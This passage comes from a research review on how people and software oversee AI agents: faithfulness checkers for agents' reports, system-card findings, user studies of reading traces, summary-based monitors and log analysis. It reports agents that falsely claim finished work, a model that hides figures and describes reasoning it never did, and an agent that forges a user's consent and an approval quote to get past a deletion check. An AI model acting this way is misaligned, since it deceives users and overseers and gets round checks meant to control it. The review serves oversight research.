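The recorded time covers only the agent's responses and tool runs, not the time the user spent reading, testing and writing the next message, so 12.71 minutes doesn't measure human labor. The recorded time also includes work that would have been necessary after an honest report. If the agent in the first case had reported that the pull request hadn't changed, someone would still have had to upload the code to the right place.

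For these reasons, an overseer can't use the 12.71 minutes as the loss L when deciding whether to read a trace. The average also covers only false claims that somebody caught. The most harmful false claims may be those that people believed, such as a claim that a fix was running.

A model labeled 40% of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of messages randomly chosen from other sessions. Researchers reviewed the labels. Excluding the first challenges, the figure was still 31%. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably about software that still didn't work rather than about the false report.

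### Checking each claim against the trace

If roughly one claim in five is unfaithful and nobody has time to check them all, software could check them first. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, which judges claims one at a time, using the four categories as a guide and without access to the user's later complaint.

They compared it with a simpler method, in which the same model, GPT-6 Astra, could search the same trace but was asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test treated the human judgments from the random sample as correct. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

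| Result | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 (recall) | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector caught more unfaithful claims and raised fewer false alarms. An overseer who checked only the claims it flagged would read 463 claims instead of 2,356 and find 421 of the 484 unfaithful ones. About 3.3% of the claims it didn't flag were unfaithful, compared with 20.5% of all claims. That rate may be low enough to accept the unflagged claims unread for a routine change, but it may be too high for claims about payments or security.

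Both methods used the same model, so the gain came from the instructions and the procedure. The experiment doesn't establish whether the four categories mattered or whether asking for a separate verdict on every claim would have been enough.

In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", although the user had to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector flagged the difference, but the plain request didn't. In another, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does this, and the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, but an overseer could resolve an alarm like that in seconds.

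The results probably make the detector look somewhat better than it is. The researchers developed the categories and tested the detector on sessions from the same collection, and they acknowledge that their judgments may share some of its errors. The detector also checks the claims in a report, so it isn't designed to find gaps the report never mentions. This matters in layered systems because delegating agents in OverclaimBench hid gaps by omission almost as often as by false claims.

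Yang and colleagues warn that if developers used such a detector as a grader in training, a model could learn to evade it instead of reporting more faithfully.

### What developers disclose about their own agents

AI companies can see much more of their agents' work than outside researchers can. When they release a model, they often publish a system card, a long document that describes the model's abilities and safety test results.

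Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a warning that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote the warning. Anthropic's researchers had given Mythos 5 a nearly finished draft of the alignment section and access to many of the company's internal discussions, then asked it to look for misrepresentations and important omissions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. It based the warning on "internal reports and preliminary measurements".

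Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and planned to analyze subagents in future assessments. The card gives no rate for the behavior, so it may be common, or staff may have seen it only a few times. The warning is still credible evidence that the problem exists, because a company has little to gain from reporting a fault its product doesn't have.

Mythos 5 also criticized the draft for understating how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. People inside and outside the company who tried Opus 5 before its release had complained about this behavior. Some of the claims rested on data Opus 5 had made up.

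In a few of the card's examples, only the model's written reasoning revealed the problem. Opus 5 calculated an answer of $3,300 to a multiple-choice accounting question, but this wasn't among the options, so it chose one of about $3,600. It noted in its reasoning that showing the total for liabilities would make this choice look inconsistent, and it left the total out. In another example, the model guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and then described a geometric analysis it hadn't done. A tool log would have been little help in these cases because the false claims were about reasoning, not commands or files.

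Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored contained misleading accounts at least as serious as the accounting example. The puzzle came from a review of the model's training, which had about 1.5 million episodes, too many to read in full. Software based on Claude Opus 4.8 summarized the episodes and then summarized the summaries, and researchers reviewed the results alongside the underlying transcripts. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims.

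A behavior that occurs in one episode in 10,000 would appear about 150 times in 1.5 million episodes, but a random sample of 400 would probably miss it. The summaries gave the researchers a chance to find such cases, but only if the summarizing model identified them as important.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, may report their work more accurately than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two describes fewer false claims of completion, based on about 4,100 simulated investigations in which one model creates a situation and another scores the tested model's behavior. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the percentage of real reports that are false.

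Anthropic also acknowledges that these simulations include little work with multiple agents. The investigating model simulates the other agents, which may not reproduce what happens when real subagents report to an orchestrator. The improvement is therefore encouraging for agents working alone but is weaker evidence about layered systems.

Anthropic's software flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes because the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On the same tasks, the figure was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for other recent models. These rates are far below the 37% in Yang and colleagues' sample, but both figures could easily be right because they measure different things. Anthropic's software flagged only clear-cut contradictions in training tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues studied real coding sessions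 and also counted claims that went beyond the evidence.

The card describes false statements being passed down the hierarchy as well as up. A user had told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review. The subagent that was supposed to post it refused, because another agent's message didn't count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and wrote its instructions as if they came from the user, including a false claim that the user had written the review personally. A separate safeguard blocked the command.

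In another case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found that the model worked around restrictions in ways like this in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The company thinks the model may be slightly more likely than its predecessor to distort users' intentions when instructing subagents, although changes in the company's safeguards and instructions could also explain the difference.

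An overseer who reads only the agents' reports would miss this kind of distortion, because a subagent could follow its instructions exactly and describe its work accurately even though the user never asked for that work. The harness has the user's actual messages, so it could pass approvals directly to the subagent or check any quoted approval against the original before allowing the action.

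## Studies of people checking agents' work

Researchers found most of the false claims described so far by comparing reports with traces, often with plenty of time and a good idea of what to look for, which overseers usually lack. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes when shown its trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

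Magentic-UI is an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its standard display describes every step in words, summarizes groups of steps, and keeps screenshots of the browser.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
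| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to catch or fix them. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

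In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser contained only two and would have been quicker to check than the log.

Participants found the standard display long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter ones:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions.
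- **Citation:** a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and a list of assumptions the agent had made.

Participants used each display to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong. They could still open the full trace. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
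|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification, but each display had different questions, and the specification's may have been easier. Participants' written explanations of their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but it can hide an error in how the agent carried out a step.

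For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to highlighted passages in the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the redesigned one, and half of the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages.

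| Result | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but only because participants accepted two more right answers. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Those who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although with so few participants this could be chance.

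The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure of themselves than people who accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful signal to look again. With the redesigned display, that difference disappeared. This result is also statistically fragile, but there is a plausible reason for it. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, and if the trace wrongly described a requirement as met, they gave it a green check mark. So participants saw something close to a work report, formatted like an inspection. Check marks from an independent reader of the trace might have helped more, but the study didn't test this.

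### How developers check agents at work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents in their jobs. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

The developers rarely watched agents work. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning, and the few who did only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had already divided the work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Correcting an agent partway through usually failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

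Developers put much of their effort in before the run, when they listed things the agent must never delete, maintained files of standing instructions, and worked out a plan with the agent. Some wrote the hardest piece of code themselves and let the agent do the rest.

Afterwards, they compared the new code with the old, ran tests, tried the software by hand or asked another model to judge it. How closely they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

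Reviewing was hard work even for experienced programmers. One spent quite a while understanding the agent's code just to change a font size. Developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might also have changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope.

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as an account of what it did | The agent departs from the plan |
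| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Skim the output, the explanation or the list of changes | The fault is in a part that looks normal |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer wouldn't recognize a mistake |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which is probably right for work that takes little effort and can be undone. But the second shortcut would have failed in the pull request case described by Yang and colleagues, where 225 tests passed even though the agent had uploaded the code to the wrong place.

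The interviews can't show how many mistakes the developers missed, because nobody checked the code they had approved. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, so their habits may not suit longer tasks or systems with several layers.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, compares three ways of overseeing agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering the agents before they start. Its examples come from a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks.

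In the auditing example, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and passed. A less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had produced the number.

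In the monitoring example, the lead researcher does a quick visual check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the researcher plots the positions of two leg tips and checks that one line rises as the other falls. If it doesn't, the agent is probably analyzing the wrong data. But the plot can miss indexing errors. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look fine.

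Passi and Singh present the lab's practice as real-time monitoring, but the lab examines its agents' outputs and traces after they finish. The plot is a good example of a specific warning sign that takes little effort to check, but it isn't evidence that people can follow an agent while it works. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom tried to do this, so there is still little evidence about whether live monitoring by people works.

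The steering example concerns how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Short instructions left the agent to make choices it might get wrong, while long ones could give away the solution and spoil the lab's test of the agent's competence. An overseer who just wants the job done can give away the solution. Telling the agent to average each fly separately would probably have prevented the shortcut. But somebody has to foresee the mistake, and overseers who have to spell out every detail lose much of the benefit of delegating.

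Steering therefore works best for known mistakes, and auditing is necessary for the rest. Passi and Singh also argue that a company shouldn't hold someone responsible for oversight without giving them the time and expertise to do it and the authority to stop the work, because otherwise that person will mainly be there to take the blame.

### Having the trace and understanding it

An overseer who can open every file may still not understand what happened. The simplest obstacle is the amount of text. Passi and Singh describe a five-agent system that was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce an answer of two city names. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes.

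Models' written reasoning is harder to follow than ordinary prose. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who tried to diagnose errors in it, described it as repetitive and badly organized. They struggled to connect premises with conclusions when a model branched off or corrected itself.

Readers also need context that the trace doesn't contain, and without enough of it to spot a mistake, even reading the whole record is a weak check. The fruit fly trace showed that the agent had used one fly, but only someone who knew the lab's method could recognize this as a mistake. One developer in the interviews had reviewed every line of a feature and released it because the lines "looked legit", but it was written in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier.

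An agent's omissions can be equally hard to see. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wondered whether the agent had overlooked better sources. They could check individual facts but couldn't tell from a list of completed steps whether the search had been thorough.

In a layered system, the relevant evidence may also be spread over several agents' records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. No agent acted on it in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs.

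Those figures are for agents, and people might do better or worse. They suggest that traces are worth keeping, because a trace often contains the contradiction before the run fails. But in the other 28% of failed runs, even a perfect reader would have found none by then.

The same study reports that people trying to identify the decisive mistake often choose a step after the one where the wrong belief first entered the plan. In the refund case, a reader might fix the orchestrator's instructions even though the testing agent made the first mistake.

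A superficial look can also leave people too confident. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Readers who missed an error trusted the reasoning almost as much as they trusted error-free reasoning. Omissions were the most dangerous errors. In 27.5% of trials with an omission, the reader missed it and still reported high trust or agreement, compared with 14.5% of trials with a contradiction.

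Delegating agents often hide a gap by not mentioning it. An overseer who reads only the summary at least knows they haven't checked the work, but one who skims the trace may believe they have and approve a payment or release they would otherwise have held back.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents are reducing people's ability to oversee them, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let agents do the work get less practice at it, pay less attention and gradually become less able to notice problems. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony of automation, in which the better a machine is, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

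Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older automated systems, which found that operators lose track of the situation when they only watch. They also cite studies of AI users, including doctors performing colonoscopies and people writing essays, which suggest that skills or mental effort can decline when AI does part of the work. Catalan, Monderin and Dizon (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, found that software engineers became less mentally engaged as a task with a coding agent went on.

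This evidence makes the argument plausible but doesn't establish the slogan. The doctors and essay writers were using AI to help with their own work, not checking an agent's. Catalan and colleagues observed a decline during tasks, but attention that fades in the afternoon may recover by the next morning. To show a lasting decline, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and measure how many mistakes they catch. Agreement among Mitchell and colleagues, the developer interviews and the Data & Society report is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because Samir Passi helped write all three.

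Mitchell and colleagues' most serious claim is a forecast about training:

1. Tired overseers approve work without examining it.
2. Developers treat these approvals as evidence of success and train the next model on them.
3. The model learns to produce what gets approved, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.
4. Overseers examine the work even less.

They call this a potential feedback loop and offer no measurements of it. Each step could happen, but developers can interrupt the loop at the second step by checking a sample of approvals against the traces before using the approvals in training.

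Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize. That difference is real, but the developers in the interviews had adapted by giving agents smaller tasks and better plans. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better displays will solve the problem. They agree that better displays would help but warn that explanations can increase unwarranted trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study gives some support to that warning.

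People may also stop checking because they lose motivation, even if they keep their skills. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, companies may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. A highly skilled reviewer who has read 200 sound reports in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Retraining that reviewer wouldn't help much, but rewarding careful review might.

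Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output to see whether overseers catch them. This would also be a good test of their argument. If an overseer rejects less work this year than last year, the agents may have improved or the overseer may have stopped looking. Comparing the overseer's catch rates for planted errors of similar difficulty in both years would distinguish these explanations.

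### An experiment comparing traces and summaries

None of these studies directly answers whether an overseer of a layered system should read the trace, the summary or both. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, both displays included the trace, so the study doesn't show how people would do with only a summary. Layered systems have received little attention. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and found a strong preference for teams of one person and one AI. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, describes human oversight of multi-agent systems as underexplored.

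The closest precedent is probably *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026). It showed people several representations of a model's reasoning in random order, with errors inserted into some of them, and asked which step was wrong. Researchers could adapt this design to layered systems as follows:

1. **Collect the runs.** Choose 12 real runs in which an orchestrator and several subagents did a job with a known correct result. Six should be sound. The other six should include false claims that a tool log contradicts, gaps that nobody reported, and errors that are visible only when the reader compares two subagents' traces.
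2. **Prepare three displays.** Participants see the orchestrator's summary, the traces, or both.
3. **Fix the time.** Everyone gets ten minutes per run, so participants with both records have to divide their time between them.
4. **Rotate the runs.** Each participant judges four runs with each display, two of them faulty. Across participants, every run appears equally often with every display, so an easy run can't favor one of them.
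5. **Record the decisions.** Participants accept or reject the work, identify the fault and rate their confidence.

The experiment would need many more people than the existing studies had. Suppose one display raises the share of faulty runs that people catch from 54%, the rate in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 145 judgments of faulty runs per display, if the judgments are independent. At two per participant, they would need about 73 people for two hours each. The third study had 24 such judgments per display, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

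The runs also have to be hard enough to show differences between displays. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with a raw trace and 16 or 17 with two visual displays, so the test couldn't show which was better. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Researchers should block such access to the environment or make it a fourth condition.

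A second version could vary how much time people have. With three minutes, they would probably do better with the summary, because few people can find anything in a long trace that quickly. With 30 minutes, they should do better with the trace, particularly at finding gaps that the summary doesn't mention. If they didn't, companies would have little reason to ask people to read whole traces, and could use the time to check the finished work instead.

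Participants in any such experiment would probably be more alert than a real overseer, since they would soon learn that half the runs were faulty. A company could test what happens when faults are rare by planting faulty runs among its employees' ordinary work. That would take months, because if only one run in 50 is faulty, someone who reviews ten runs a day would see about one faulty run a week.

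## Tests of software that reads agents' records for the supervisor

People miss mistakes in traces, and large systems produce far more traces than anyone can read. As a middle course, a separate model can read the traces and point the overseer to the places that matter. For the payments service, the model might return one line: "A refund test expected 1,200 yen and got 1,199; see line 3,114 of the testing agent's log." The engineer could open the log at that line in a few seconds and judge how serious the failure was without relying on the model's assessment.

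### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic built an early version of this to watch for misuse by its customers. In October 2024, it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a single request doesn't show which. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the company's method:

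1. **Summarize each interaction.** A model reduces a request and Claude's response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. **Summarize the summaries.** Hundreds of these summaries fit in a model's context window at once. The model writes a report, usually on one user's activity, and cites representative interactions.
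3. **Flag cases.** The model assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions. The instructions also ask it to flag harmful activity that the definitions don't cover.
4. **Open the records.** A person reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the person reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Without the random sample in the last step, the model that wrote the report would also choose all the evidence for it.

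Staff checked the first step by comparing summaries with the original records. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. But if 2% of summaries leave out something important, that would affect 20,000 in every million, and the second step can't restore what is missing. Sumers and colleagues found the higher-level reports reliable in practice, but reviewers opened the records only when a report looked suspicious, so they could find false alarms but not harmful activity wrongly described as innocent.

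Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on agents in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave nine models 52 harmful tasks on an isolated computer, such as disabling its firewall, and had other models monitor them. Monitors that saw the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its commands detected 77% of the harmful tasks on average. Hierarchical summaries improved detection by up to 13%, but that comparison covered only one agent and two monitors. Tian and colleagues measured detection only on harmful tasks, so a monitor that raised the alarm every time would have scored 100%.

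More text didn't always help the monitors. In one job, an agent overloaded the computer's processor and then shut the machine down. A monitor that saw only the commands flagged this as harmful, but when the same monitor also saw the agent's reasoning, it accepted the actions as a legitimate stress test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes later searches of much larger collections for test runs in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The first search relied on an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the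 second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A report is easier to check if each claim leads back to the record behind it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a program that runs alongside a coding agent and draws these links:

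1. Ordinary software copies the session's messages, commands and results unchanged, and marks any entries it doesn't recognize.
2. The program groups these records into units of work, such as a command with its output. Files, plots and tables become units too.
3. A model groups the units into phases, such as inspecting data, doing the work, checking it and stating a conclusion.
4. The model adds labeled links. For example, a command "produces" a file, a change is "checked by" a test, and a result "supports" a claim.

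The overseer can start from a claim in the final report, follow the links back and open the original output. In one demonstration, an agent analyzed a year of air-quality readings and described how pollution varied over the day. The links led from that description to a plot, then to the script that drew it, along with a first attempt that had crashed and the fix.

The second demonstration is closer to the supervisor's problem. An agent added a feature to NetworkX, a Python library, and reported a passing test run. The links showed that the first tests had covered the main feature and that the agent had later added an error check with its own test. The reader could therefore see both that the tests had passed and what each one checked.

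*LEDGER* presents only these two demonstrations as results. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often the links are right or whether people catch more mistakes with them. They warn that the model's links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the display keeps the original records accessible. In the refund case, a model might well link "flaky" to the rerun that passed and label the rerun as support. The label would be wrong, but the link would still take the engineer to the right part of the log.

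In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) measured their system's accuracy on published fact-checking data, not on agents' work. The system received 2,335 claims, each with a packet of evidence, and had to decide how the evidence related to the claim. It was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best simpler method.

An overseer cares more about which claims the system sends back for a person to check. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with contradictory, missing or mixed evidence (89%), but also 295 of the 900 sound ones (33%). Suppose it had the same error rates on 1,000 claims from coding agents, of which 205 were unfaithful, the same proportion as in Yang and colleagues' sample. The overseer would have to check about 442 claims, more than half of them sound, and would miss only about 24 unfaithful ones among the 558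 that the system passed. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues designed for coding agents, raised far fewer false alarms.

*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a different way to limit how much models have to read. One model reads the trace once and writes a factual record, called a ledger, without judging anything. Other models then check the ledger against a company's policies, one policy at a time. A structured version of the ledger has seven sections, including a list of every action that changed something, a count of operations, and a comparison between the identifiers the agent used and those it had found earlier, which could expose a refund to the wrong customer.

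The company can write a new policy later and check old runs against it without reading their traces again. But the checking models never see the original trace, so if the ledger's writer leaves out the order in which the tests ran because nobody knew it would matter, no later checker can recover it. *LEDGER*'s links avoid this problem if somebody follows them.

### Scores that misled until someone read the logs

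A test score is an extreme summary, because it reduces thousands of an agent's actions to a pass or a fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a score gave the wrong impression until someone read the traces, which the paper calls logs.

Some scores were too high because agents in cybersecurity tests found the answers on blogs and coding agents looked up the finished fix in a project's history. Other scores were too low. A scoring bug made one set of tests underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. A score can also be correct but less useful than it looks. In one study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed a well-known programming test.

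Kirgis and colleagues' own example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays a customer service representative and another model plays the customer. The researchers had models read the traces of 13 agents and then checked each of the 50 tasks by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

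The score doubled partly because of arithmetic. Agents almost never passed the faulty tasks five times out of five, so removing half of the tasks was bound to nearly double the score. The result therefore depends on whether the removed tasks really were faulty. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost every agent failed, which could have led them to mistake hard tasks for faulty ones. But they checked each task by hand, and another team had separately found many of the same faults.

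Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the traces also showed that customers who argued with GPT-4 Turbo were about four times as likely to get a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy didn't allow.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. One is that better-designed tests would make log reading unnecessary. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent might find, and the cases above support them. Another is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that takes a shortcut has still succeeded. They reply that a test should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. This reply is convincing for tests but less so for a single finished job. If the engineer only needs to know whether refunds are correct, checking the refunds may be enough.

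The third objection is that models that read logs also make mistakes, and reading long traces is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behavior in a trace is much easier than doing the work, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read traces competently. This is plausible but needs testing for each behavior, and they recommend comparing the model's labels with human labels on traces that weren't used to write its instructions.

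They also recommend choosing the purpose first, as does *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide. The purpose determines which mistakes the overseer can tolerate. If the software is looking for deleted databases, false alarms do little harm, because there will be few alarms and a person can check them all, but a missed deletion could be very harmful. If the overseer wants to estimate how often agents skip files, missed cases and false alarms both distort the estimate.

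### Patterns across many traces

Some problems are visible only when someone compares many runs. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system that looks for them. It is itself a layered system:

1. An orchestrator receives a question, such as why an agent keeps failing.
2. Subagents called scouts read a sample of traces and propose explanations.
3. The orchestrator chooses which explanations to test.
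4. Subagents called investigators test one explanation each against every trace, and label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
5. The orchestrator repeats these steps as needed, then writes a report containing only the confirmed explanations. Each comes with its frequency and the traces that show it.

In an example from a set of expert-level academic questions, 112 runs used Python and got the wrong answer. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but solved the wrong mathematical problem. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs but never found the mistake, because it checked only that the calculation was internally consistent. Someone reading one of these traces would see clean code and a successful check.

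Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports help people. Twelve professional engineers each had 90 minutes to improve the prompts and tools of an agent that edits spreadsheets. Half received a report from Insights Generator, and the other half received one from Claude Code with subagents. The original agent passed 27.0% of new tasks. The agents passed 57.4% after changes by engineers who had the Insights Generator report and 43.2% after changes by those who had the Claude Code report, a statistically significant difference.

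No group of engineers worked without a report, so the 30-point rise over the original agent doesn't show how much the report helped. A second experiment suggests that this omission matters. A coding agent with no report or traces improved the spreadsheet agent's pass rate from 41–44% to 78%. With reports from Insights Generator, the rate reached 84%, so most of the improvement came without any reading of traces.

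The comparison between the two groups of engineers is fairer, but everyone in a group received the same report. So the experiment compares one good report with one less useful one, and another pair might give a different gap. On a harder set of professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, the original agent scored 19.4% and the two groups' scores were 20.5% and 18.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

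Because scouts read only a sample, they can easily miss a rare fault, and no investigator will then look for it.

### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

A model that reads a failed run can usually offer a convincing explanation of what went wrong. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested such explanations by acting on them. They built a simulated online store in which agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock, and in which software can restore any earlier moment exactly. The test has four steps:

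1. A model reads the whole failed run, then names one step and a replacement action.
2. The software restores the store to the moment before that step and carries out the replacement.
3. The original agent continues from there, five separate times.
4. The software does the same with the agent's *original* action, to see how often the agent would have recovered anyway.

The score is the difference between the two success rates:

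causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds, but its e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. The table shows three of the diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different e-mail at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
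| Look up an order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Change the refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The last diagnosis was only one step away from the most successful one, and it made a recoverable run fail every time. A person might easily have accepted that diagnosis.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 points across 62 failures, but there was no statistically significant difference between any two models. Choosing a step at random and repeating the original action gave a repair of about zero, as expected. The agent still succeeded 28% of the time after this, so a useless diagnosis could have looked fairly good without that comparison.

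Canale and Soulis also scored the models on whether they named the step that most other models named. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on that measure but eighth on causal repair, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for testing the step they agree on.

A successful repair doesn't always identify the original cause, because an agent may go wrong at step 10 and still be recoverable at step 40. Replay also works only if someone can restore the system, which is easy for a code repository but impossible for a payment that has left the bank. The refund test is a good candidate for replay because the engineer could restore the repository, run the tests in their original order, and clear the leftover fraction of a yen between refunds. If the failure disappeared, that would be strong evidence against the "flaky" explanation.

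### Checking actions before they run

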